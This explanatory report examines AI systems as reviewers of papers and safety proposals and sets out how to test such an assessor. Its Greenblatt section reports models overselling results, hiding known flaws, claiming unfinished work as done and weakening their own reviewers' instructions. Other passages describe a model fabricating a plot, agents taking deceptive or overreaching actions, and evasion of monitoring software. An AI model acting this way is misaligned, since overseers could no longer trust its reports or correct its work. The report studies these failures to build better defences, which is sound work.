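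Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% changed their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% excludes reviewers who were selected for feedback but got no suggestions, mostly because their reviews didn't need any. Even if none of those reviewers changed anything, the rate for the whole selected group would be about 22%, so the feedback clearly had an effect. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89% of 100 cases. But all 100 came from reviewers who had followed most of the advice, so the typical review probably improved less.

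None of this shows that the reviews became more accurate. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of open models. The system pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The new question is more specific, but the reviewer may have replaced a mistaken complaint with a new demand. The system rarely commented on misunderstandings, because its designers required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage.

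The feedback didn't significantly change the average scores either. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. For a safety team, the trial supports using an AI system to make an expert's objections clearer, while the expert remains responsible for whether they are right.

### AI reviews for every paper at AAAI-26

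AAAI, another large AI conference, went further and had an AI system review the papers themselves. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot in which all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. The system worked in stages, looking for problems in each paper's story (how the paper defines its problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then criticising its own draft before writing the final version. It could also run code and search the literature. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under a dollar per paper.

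The AI reviews contained no scores or accept-or-reject recommendations. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the pilot can't show how often the system would have approved bad papers.

Authors and committee members submitted 5,834 responses rating both kinds of review on nine criteria, using a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six criteria, with the largest lead (0.67 points) on identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

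These ratings only measure opinions, and a review can be useful without being accurate. The mix of raters also differed between the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and they preferred AI reviews more strongly than any other group. Authors might resent human reviewers for low scores, and the AI system gave no scores. Resentment can't fully explain the preference, because authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough.

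The committee members' answers are more informative, because they had to reach a decision about the paper. Around 47% agreed that the AI review found a concern a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. In the written comments, the most frequent complaint about the reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

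Biswas and colleagues found a similar weakness in a test with planted errors. A model inserted 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference, and a judge model checked whether each review had found the error:

| Type of planted error | Found by a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
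| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All types | 43% | 64% |

The full system beat the single prompt on every type of error but still missed more than half of the errors about significance. The stage that looked specifically for these errors found 82 of 154, but the final reviews mentioned only 69, so the system left out at least 13 errors it had found. The test didn't measure how many of the system's other criticisms were wrong.

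### Inflated scores

Many reviewers use AI systems on their own initiative. ICLR requires them to disclose this and holds them responsible for what the system writes. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. A detection tool had labelled 21% of them as AI-generated. Unlike the reviews in the AAAI pilot, those labelled as AI-generated include scores, which tend to be high.

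Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, compared AI-assisted reviews with other reviews of the same paper for 10,945 ICLR papers. The AI-assisted reviews gave scores about a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale. The difference was almost half a point for weak papers and close to zero for strong ones. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises an earlier study that found a difference of about 0.14 points.

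Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Reviewers who let an AI system write part of a review may have read the paper less carefully and so have fewer objections to it, regardless of what the system contributed.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers without human help. Its scores for ICLR 2025 papers were on average at least 1.6 points higher than human reviewers' scores, and almost all of them fell between 6 and 7 regardless of the paper's quality. These reviews were much more lenient than the AI-assisted ones, which suggests that people who use AI systems either correct much of the leniency or use the system mainly to write up their own opinions.

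Newer models also give high scores by default. Human reviewers gave ICLR 2026 papers an average of 4.3. On a sample of 60 of these papers, Baumann and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave an average of 7.3 and Claude gave 6.1. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports 6.8 for GPT-5 and 7.9 for models from the Llama and Qwen families.

If an AI reviewer gives almost every paper a 6 or a 7, weak and strong papers get nearly the same score, and subtracting points from every paper won't separate them. If the only problem were that every score was two points too high, the conference could easily fix it by subtracting two points.

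Asking AI reviewers to be strict doesn't solve this problem either. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) had five models score 120 ICLR papers. With a standard prompt, all five gave higher average scores than the human reviewers. With a strict prompt, three gave lower average scores than the humans. The strict prompt lowered one Gemini model's average by about 1.3 points but barely improved how well its ranking of the papers matched the human ranking (the correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.46). SoundnessBench's strict prompt had a similar effect.

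The average AI score also predicted the conference's acceptance decisions less well than the average human score, with an AUROC of 0.710 compared with 0.822 on the 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review. This probably overstates the difference, because people wrote most of the four or so reviews each paper received, which made the human average less noisy. The decision-makers had also seen the scores, and may have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written.

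Adding more AI reviewers would help only a little. In the sample of 60 papers, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. If these figures hold for every pair of reviewers, the average score of n AI reviewers has a correlation with the human score of

0.15 × √n / √(1 + 0.49 × (n − 1))

The formula gives about 0.19 for five AI reviewers and never more than 0.21, however many the conference adds. The 0.15 is very uncertain with so few papers, but the formula shows how little extra reviewers help when they make similar errors. The AI reviews also reused the same phrases. Claude used "how does the method handle" in reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

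Unlike the physics study, the field data don't clearly show that AI reviewers prefer AI-written work. Sharma and colleagues found no clear favouritism when they compared papers of similar quality. AI-assisted reviews had at first seemed especially kind to AI-assisted papers, but they were lenient to weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak submissions. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes a detection company's analysis in which AI reviews gave AI-written papers lower scores than human-written ones. The lower quality of many AI-written papers could explain that result.

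A model that is lenient on one task can be strict on another. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the reviews of 230 papers and asked for a final decision on each. It accepted only 44, all of which were among the 107 that the conference had accepted. Measured against the conference's decisions, its false approval rate was zero and its recall was 41%. A laboratory could therefore try giving an AI assessor the experts' objections before asking for its verdict, though the experts would still be doing much of the judging.

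### Greenblatt's experience with AI reviewers

Conference reviewers usually judge a finished paper. In safety research, an AI system may also review another system's work during a project, and the review can determine what happens next. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described this in detail in April 2026, based mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Greenblatt often gave the models long, difficult tasks and let them work without supervision. He found that they oversold their results, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. In one case, a model built a dataset of questions that were supposed to require several steps of reasoning, but they gave away the answer to one step. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neat sample and didn't mention the problem, but it pointed out the flaw immediately when he asked whether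 there were any issues.

He therefore used separate copies of the model as reviewers. When he told them to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions of the work, they gave a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward cases. On harder work, he noticed four recurring failures:

- When a model launched its own reviewer, it sometimes wrote instructions that made the review much less critical.
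- A model's write-up sometimes convinced reviewers that it had achieved something when it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had been told to look for the exact type of cheating involved.
- Reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poorly correlated with real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.
- Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it and what type to expect.

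The third failure is a serious problem for a laboratory that picks the best of many attempts. Suppose ten runs attempt the same problem and three cheat. Each honest run makes 6 points of progress and is rated 6, while each cheating run makes 2 points of progress and is rated 8. Choosing a run at random yields 4.8 points on average, but choosing the top-rated run yields only 2. Selecting by rating is worse than choosing at random here because the rating errors favour the worst runs, unlike the random errors in the earlier model of selection.

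Greenblatt tried checklists, additional reviewers and a planning agent that sent unfinished work back. He estimates that measures tailored to a specific problem resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another. Reviewers also seemed to have worse judgement when the project was using regular AI reviews to decide what to work on. He guesses that work optimised to pass one kind of review also becomes better at passing others.

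Prompting a reviewer to be critical could also backfire. When Greenblatt asked a model to look for issues, it sometimes took the request as a hint that there was one. Once, it repeatedly asked him where the issue was when none existed.

Greenblatt also relays a report that an earlier Anthropic model, in some situations, made up bad reasons why a research agenda wouldn't help with safety, apparently in reaction to the agenda's general flavour. He couldn't reproduce this in a quick test on Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so it remains hearsay. If true, it would be an example of a persuasive assessment that is too harsh.

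### The apparent-success-seeking hypothesis

Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the models try to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. If the grader can't tell a completed task from one that only looks complete, both earn the same reward, and the second may take less work.

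He suspects that this comes from a mixture of habits rewarded in training and something like motivated reasoning. He doesn't think it is deliberate sabotage or that the models are pursuing a single coherent goal. If he is right, AI assessors should have the same problem, because a review of a difficult proposal is also hard to grade.

Another explanation is that the models may not be capable enough to do the work well or notice what they have missed. Greenblatt acknowledges that he often can't tell which explanation is right. The dataset example seems to favour his hypothesis, because the model could identify the flaw when asked. But the model may not have looked for problems until he asked, since showing someone a sample is a different task.

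He gives a roughly 70% chance that these behaviours will be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to usefulness. He gives about a 45% chance that they will be virtually eliminated. Both forecasts assume tasks as difficult for future models as his were for the models he used.

Greenblatt is much less optimistic about fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, which safety assessment often involves. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist in these tasks.

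### Replies and later evidence

A commenter on Greenblatt's post who works at an AI laboratory argued that it left out some good news. The commenter said that current models don't scheme or strategically cover up their mistakes, and generally admit them when asked directly. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including the last point.

Another comment quotes the physicist Matthew Schwartz on a case where direct questions failed. Schwartz used Claude to help write a paper, and Claude adjusted parameters to make plots match. After some corrections, it said it could find no more errors, but Schwartz later discovered that it had made up much of one plot.

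AI reviewers can raise pointless objections as well as miss serious flaws. The head of a security company said that when the company's AI scanner finds nothing wrong with a customer's code, it tends to report statements that are accurate but don't describe real problems.

Another commenter argued that many hard-to-check tasks are only hard to check at first. Nobody can tell on the first day whether a strategy memo is right, but after six months some of its predictions will have come true or failed. This is a good reason to keep an AI assessor's reviews of research plans and score them later. Scoring reviews later is less useful for deployment decisions, where waiting could be dangerous.

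Later evidence supports parts of both accounts. One commenter noted that Anthropic claimed improvements in many of these behaviours when it released Opus 4.7. As mentioned earlier, though, that model still often tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concludes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. But METR knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios where agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

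A report from one experienced user can show that a failure happens and suggest how. Greenblatt's examples are specific enough for others to look for the same behaviour, and several commenters described similar experiences. But his report can't show how common the failures are. He says his tasks were unusually hard and had less supervision than most, and he doesn't give a count of correct and incorrect reviews. He also knows only about the failures he eventually noticed, so his examples leave out any cases where the worker and the reviewer together succeeded in misleading him.

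### METR on agents' judgement

METR reached a related conclusion with more information than any outside user has. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026.

METR found that agents do well where progress is easy to verify. For example, they can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take human experts weeks. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, public reports and information from the companies about their own use of agents. The challenges included hacking METR's infrastructure and working out how to imitate sunlight.

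This finding doesn't measure how AI systems compare with experts at judging safety proposals. The agents had to carry out the challenges themselves, which may be harder than assessing somebody else's attempt, and there were only eight open-ended challenges. But the weakness is relevant because many safety proposals involve an adversary. To assess a plan for catching a scheming model, a reviewer has to work out how such a model might avoid detection.

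### Outside reviews of developers' safety claims

METR's report is an assessment of AI developers, and METR describes the pressures it faced in producing it. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but leaving out borderline criticisms while keeping borderline praise can still make the overall picture too favourable.

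An AI assessor has no working relationship with the developer to protect. However, the developer may have trained the assessor, and whoever requests the review chooses the assessor's instructions and which documents it sees.

A developer's own safety report may not match what users experience. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 considerably less well behaved than Anthropic's reports had led him to expect. He attributes this partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic relying too heavily on its own measures, and he thinks commercial incentives may also have played a role. An AI reviewer that read only the report could check its reasoning but couldn't discover this difference.

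Access to the process behind a piece of work can help a reviewer assess it. In one exercise, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI agent and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. According to METR, the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the notes and brainstorming behind the attack. Similarly, an AI assessor might find more problems in a safety argument if it could see the team's discarded experiments and earlier drafts.

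### Two AI research projects that experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare case where experts and AI reviewers judged the same AI-run research. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing credits, to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

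The authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had done all the engineering without human help and had proposed directions similar to the authors' own. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets that were artificial or selected by hand, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both stopped before spending half of their model budget.

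The AI reviews were much closer to the experts' verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews of their drafts from another AI agent and from external AI tools. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the problems the experts later identified. The agents typically responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

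This result is more encouraging than Greenblatt's account, possibly because the reviewers were applying the familiar standard of whether a paper belongs at a leading conference. But both papers were bad, so the experiment shows only that the AI reviewers could reject bad work.

The experts may have been biased as well, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues accepted this risk because ordinary peer review is noisy and developers can submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results.

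The agents in these projects failed mainly in how they used the reviews. A laboratory might have the same problem if it let AI agents revise a safety proposal in response to AI criticism. The agents could add to the proposal's list of limitations without fixing the flawed experiment.

### When experiments can replace the reviewer

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers reduce the need for a reviewer's judgement by testing each proposal. The project covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, that already have public benchmarks. For each failure, five agents using Opus 4.8 proposed methods for training a small open model to behave better. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a separate program then scored the trained model.

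The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated c, the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is

score = (c₁ × c₂ × c₃)^(1/3)

A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on the third would score 0, while an ordinary average would give it 53%. The agents therefore couldn't get a good score by improving on only some of the benchmarks.

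Anthropic used several other measures to prevent misleading results. It disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and the agents never saw the test questions. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it couldn't change once the results were known. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden training data, and another checked that the code matched the description. These monitors are also AI assessors, but they answer questions narrow enough that a person can verify the answers by reading the code.

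For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for final testing did better than the untrained model in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

The comparison with human researchers is weaker evidence. The best AI method for each failure was chosen from about 150, so it probably benefited from some luck. The human researchers also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. Anthropic acknowledges both problems.

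This approach suits proposals that a laboratory can test quickly, cheaply and safely. It reduces the risk that persuasive writing affects the verdict, because a well-written description doesn't raise a method's score. But people still have to choose the benchmarks and decide what a good score means. The deception benchmarks, for example, measure whether a model under pressure says something it knows to be false, so a good score is weak evidence about unprompted lies.

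Anthropic distinguishes these well-measured failures from tasks that are hard to supervise, such as finding information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. For the detector plan, automated researchers could improve a probe on known types of lies and test it on types they hadn't seen, but deciding whether to rely on it in the next model would still require judgement.

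## How to test an AI assessor before relying on it

Suppose a laboratory gets several hundred safety proposals a year and wants an AI assessor to decide which ones its researchers read. The laboratory needs its own test, because published benchmarks use other proposals, other prompts and often older models, so they are weak evidence about whether this will work.

The team should first settle everything that affects a verdict: the model version, the prompt, the documents the assessor can see, and the rule that turns its answer into "approve" or "reject". It can use some of its test proposals to adjust the prompt, but should not look at the rest until the end. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that tuned an AI judge of code quality on ten cases and got a judge that fit those ten better than it fit human judgement in general.

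### Four sources of reference labels

Each source of labels misses something, so the test combines four.

| Source | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Finished but unpublished experiments | Wrong predictions about what will work | Errors on proposals that nobody chose to run, or can run yet |
| Proposals with a planted flaw, and their sound twins | Overlooked flaws and invented ones | Blindness to flaws that nobody thought to plant |
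| Structured expert judgements | Poor judgement where no experiment can settle the question | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Matched pairs that differ only in framing | Verdicts that depend on wording or on who asks | Errors that stay the same under every framing |

The team collects unpublished experiments that it or its partners have finished, including the failures. It gives the assessor each plan as it stood before the work began, since a plan written afterwards tends to hint at the result. The assessor then states the probability of a specific outcome, such as a probe catching at least 80% of lies in an unfamiliar style. The main weakness of this test is that laboratories run the proposals they like, so they have no results for the ones they rejected. Running a small random sample of rejected proposals would help fill this gap.

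One way to test an assessor is to plant flaws in sound proposals. A researcher adds a serious flaw to one copy of a proposal and a harmless change of the same length to another, so that signs of editing don't reveal the flaw. A colleague who doesn't know which version is which confirms that the flaw matters. The assessor sees the two versions in separate sessions, as it would in real use, so the team can measure how often it approves flawed proposals and what share of the planted flaws it finds. For safety arguments, a useful flaw to plant is a claim that two tests are independent when both rely on the same role-played lies.

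**Framing pairs** need no label for quality, because the verdict shouldn't change between the two versions. The consistency checks in ACCoRD work in a similar way. One version might say that the user wrote the plan and the other that a rival group did. Suppose the team sends 200 proposals in both versions and 30 verdicts change, 24 in the user's favour and 6 against. If authorship made no difference, a split this uneven would happen only about once in 700 tests. The team should also send some identical requests twice, because a model's verdicts can vary between them. An assessor that approves everything passes this part of the test perfectly, so a good result means little without the other three parts.

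### Gathering expert judgements with the IDEA protocol

Asking a few senior colleagues for their opinion is a poor way to get labels. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, cite evidence that experience and reputation often don't predict who will judge well under uncertainty. They recommend a structured procedure whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

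1. Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
2. The experts see one another's anonymous estimates and discuss the reasons behind them, with a facilitator who draws out opposing views.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them.

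Nobody has to agree with the group, so a confident speaker has less power to force a consensus. Discussion also reveals when people have read a question differently, a common cause of disagreement in TASTE's similar discussion stage. Hemming and colleagues tried the protocol with 76 participants on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would wash ashore. The pooled estimates were almost always better than those of individuals.

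*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test to judging research proposals. Five groups of five people estimated whether 25 findings in social and behavioural science had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The average estimate was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings. After discussion, 254 individual estimates improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. The average Brier score fell by only 0.03, so most of the accuracy was there before the discussion.

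Experts can also share a bias that discussion won't remove. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier study of five cancer experiments in which 73% of the experts' forecasts predicted a successful replication, but all five replications failed. A safety team can check for this bias by mixing some of its own unpublished experiments into the experts' questions. A sensible minimum is 20 to 25 experiments, since Wintle and colleagues' team had found Brier scores unstable with fewer than 20 questions per person. The team can also use the results to decide whose estimates deserve more weight, and to test whether it helps to give researchers proposals from their own narrow specialities, as Baig and colleagues recommend.

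The protocol works best on questions with a factual answer. For example, the team might ask for the probability that the planned experiment would reveal a detector that fails on unprompted lies, rather than asking whether the plan is good. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* similarly recommends that journals base editorial decisions on a transparent combination of diverse opinions.

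Having experts label proposals takes a lot of time, though. Wintle and colleagues allowed about half an hour per finding, which is 2.5 hours of expert time for a group of five. At that rate, 100 proposals would take 250 hours, so it makes sense to save the experts for proposals that can't be labelled from the other sources.

### Controls for shortcuts

An assessor can get the right answer for the wrong reason, most obviously by remembering the paper that reported the result. Testing it on unpublished work, without internet access, largely prevents this. For published work, the team can remove the names of methods, as Ho and colleagues did, and drop any proposal whose authors or results the model can name. Human judges need the same control. Wintle and colleagues excluded ten findings that had been in the news, and asked participants to stay out of a discussion if they were confident they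 knew the outcome.

When the assessor compares proposals, the order in which it sees them can affect its answer. The team should show each pair in both orders and report how often the answer changes, because averaging the two answers hides the problem. If the assessor scores proposals one at a time, the team should start a new session for each so that a strong proposal doesn't make the next one look worse.

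One way to control for length is to put every proposal into the same format, as Baig and colleagues did with 200 to 250 words. But shortening a plan can remove the detail that determines whether it would work. Another option is to keep natural lengths and make sure good and bad proposals are equally likely to be long. The team should then check how well a rule based on length alone would judge the proposals, since an assessor that can't beat this rule isn't worth using.

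The test should control for both the stated and the actual author of each proposal. Testers can vary the stated author at random, as in the framing pairs. The actual author also affects the style, so good and bad proposals should include the same share of AI-written text, preferably from models unrelated to the assessor. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how web pages get into AI systems' answers, gives similar advice for any AI judge. It also recommends keeping at least one measure that doesn't depend on an AI judge. In this test, that measure is the experimental results.

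### How many proposals the test needs

If an assessor gets a share p of n independent pairs right, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 92 pairs, as in TASTE, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of 10 points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

Planning a test requires a slightly different calculation. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting that an assessor with a true accuracy of 60% is better than guessing, using the usual two-sided 5% test. It needs

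n = ((1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.10)² ≈ 194 pairs

The standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.50 when accuracy is 50% and 0.49 when it is 60%, and 0.10 is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 92 pairs, that chance is slightly below 50%.

The calculation assumes that no proposal appears twice. If an assessor misjudges a proposal that appears in ten pairs, it may get all ten wrong for the same reason. For groups of m pairs whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.2, the test needs about 310 pairs instead of 194. Using each proposal only once avoids this increase, but 194 pairs then require 388 proposals.

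Detecting rare false approvals also takes a large test. If an assessor approves none of 60 flawed proposals, its true false approval rate could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 flawed proposals with no false approvals.

### Correcting the approval rate

Once the assessor is in use, the laboratory may want to know what share of its incoming proposals are good. The share that the assessor approves is a biased answer, because it includes false approvals and leaves out good proposals that the assessor rejected. Let g be the share of good proposals, R the recall on good proposals and F the false approval rate. The approval rate A is then

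A = R × g + F × (1 − g)

Solving for g gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

g = (A − F) / (R − F)

In SoundnessBench, the average model had a recall of 91.8% and a false approval rate of 74.0%. If such an assessor approves 80% of a laboratory's proposals, the estimated share of good ones is

(0.80 − 0.74) / (0.918 − 0.74) ≈ 34%

If it approves 85%, the estimate is about 62%.

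A 5-point change in approvals moves the estimate by 28 points because this assessor approves good and bad proposals at such similar rates. It would approve 74% of proposals if all were bad and 91.8% if all were good. Those rates are only 17.8 points apart, so each 1-point change in the approval rate moves the estimated share of good proposals by 5.6 points. Even with 1,000 proposals and perfectly known error rates, chance variation in the approval rate alone would give the 34% estimate a margin of error of about 14 points.

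An approval rate below 74% or above 91.8% would put the estimated share of good proposals below 0% or above 100%. If the rate is well outside this range, the assessor's error rates have probably changed. The correction also applies only to the group as a whole. At an approval rate of 80%, about 39% of the approved proposals would be good, but the formula can't identify which ones.

### Validating AI judges with a few human labels

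In practice, the team has to estimate R and F from a limited number of proposals with human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how this uncertainty affects the corrected estimate. If the assessor has judged a very large number of proposals, and people have labelled m₀ bad ones and m₁ good ones, the margin of error is roughly

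1.96 × √((1 − g)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + g² × R(1 − R)/m₁) / (R − F)

Suppose the true share of good proposals is 34% and the team can afford 200 human labels:

| How the team uses its 200 labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| To correct an assessor with 91.8% recall and 74% false approvals | 34 points |
| To correct an assessor with 90% recall and 20% false approvals | 8 points |
| To label a random sample of the proposals, ignoring the assessor | 7 points |

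The two corrections assume 100 good and 100 bad labelled proposals. With the more lenient assessor, the estimate could be anywhere from 0% to about 68%. The team would get a far better estimate by ignoring the assessor and counting the good proposals in a random sample.

Lee and colleagues show that this is a general problem. If an assessor is equally accurate on good and bad items, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction can beat using the same labels directly. None of the seven AI judges they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came close, and a weaker model passed on an easier benchmark. The correction also lets a team choose how to divide its labels between good and bad proposals. If the assessor makes most of its mistakes on bad proposals, for example, the team generally needs more labels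 for bad ones.

The correction is useful mainly because the team can reuse its labels. Lee and colleagues prove that it still works when a later batch has a different share of good proposals, provided that R and F stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when they change. One AI judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. The gap between its recall and its false approval rate was 38 points for one model's answers and 9 points for the other's. For biology, a correction that used the same error rates for both models could confidently rank the worse model first.

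A safety team would face this problem if it measured an assessor's errors on human-written proposals and then used it on AI-written ones. Suppose the assessor approves 74% of bad human-written proposals and 79% of bad AI-written ones, but the same share of good proposals in both groups. If it approves 80% of the AI-written proposals, about 8% of them are good, but a team using the 74% figure would report 34%. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap separately for each group before sharing error rates between them, which requires some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

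Prediction-powered inference, another method that Fiedler tests, copes better with weak assessors. People label a random sample of the current proposals, and the assessor judges both the sample and all the rest. The estimate is

share of good proposals in the sample + λ × (approval rate on the rest − approval rate on the sample)

The number λ depends on how closely the assessor's verdicts follow the human labels. If they are unrelated, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. The labelled sample must come from the same mix of proposals as the unlabelled ones, so last year's labels can't be reused. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that predicts the human label from the assessor's verdict, then uses the labelled sample to correct the predictions' average error.

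All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the experts overrate a certain kind of safety argument, the corrected figure will have the same bias, and its margin of error won't account for it.

### A final round with proposals optimised for approval

So far, the people who wrote the test proposals haven't been trying to please this assessor. That changes once the laboratory relies on it, because people learn what it approves and AI systems may be trained on its scores. Because of Goodhart's law, the assessor may then become less accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that in the code-quality project, the optimiser favoured the cases that the judge got wrong because points were easiest to gain there.

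The final round tests whether rewriting a flawed proposal can win approval without fixing the flaw. A separate AI system rewrites each planted-flaw proposal to raise the assessor's score, sees the new score and tries again, but must leave the experimental design unchanged. It does the same with the matching proposals without the flaw. Researchers who can't see the scores confirm that each planted flaw is still there and that the text still describes it honestly. The team then records how the false approval rate changes with the number of rewrites. If it rises from 20% to 60%, the original 20% isn't a safe guide to how the assessor will perform in use.

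Some of the rise could come from clearer writing. To measure how much, researchers have another copy of the rewriting system make the same number of revisions for clarity without seeing any scores. In a second version of the round, the author may also change the experiment, as real authors would. Researchers then have to label the results again, because some revisions will have removed the flaw.

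Generating many proposals and keeping the one with the highest score is a milder kind of pressure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) tested both kinds on a model transcribing 748 images of tables. The model revised its work eight times using an AI judge's feedback, and a program compared every version with the correct table. The revisions produced better versions, but the judge's scores didn't identify them. The paper doesn't reject AI judges as evaluators, and its task is far from safety research, but it shows why a team should test selection separately from ordinary scoring.

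If the assessor fails, rewriting its instructions may not be enough. The code-quality team spent four rounds tightening definitions and adding rules, but agreement with expert labels on 54 programs started at 46% and stayed between 43% and 46%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 52%, only three more programs than at the start. Any repaired assessor needs testing on new proposals, because its developers have fitted it to the old ones. Passing is also limited evidence, because a more capable author might find weaknesses that the test's author missed.

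### Setting the threshold

The team still has to decide how sure the assessor must be before it approves a proposal. Let C be the cost of a false approval and B the cost of rejecting a good proposal. If the assessor gives a calibrated probability p that a proposal is good, approval has the lower expected cost when

p > C / (B + C)

The threshold for approval is 20% if a false approval wastes a week of computing and missing a good idea is four times as bad. It rises to 99% if a false approval is 99 times as bad as a false rejection. Checking that an assessor is calibrated at that level would again take hundreds of proposals.

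Many assessors give only a verdict, so the choice is between prompts. SoundnessBench's average rates show how the costs affect this choice. If 10% of proposals are good, the expected cost per proposal is 0.9 × F × C + 0.1 × (1 − R) × B. The cheapest policy is then:

| Cost of missing a good proposal, compared with a false approval | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| More than 28 times as high | Approve everything |
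| About 9 to 28 times as high | Use the standard prompt |
| About 5 to 9 times as high | Use the strict prompt |
| Less than 5 times as high | Approve nothing on the assessor's word |

The middle rows could reasonably apply to a laboratory choosing cheap pilot studies. The bottom row applies to a decision to deploy a dangerous system, because a false approval does far more harm than a false rejection. An assessor with these error rates could still help by pointing out flaws for people to check, but its approval shouldn't count as a reason to deploy.
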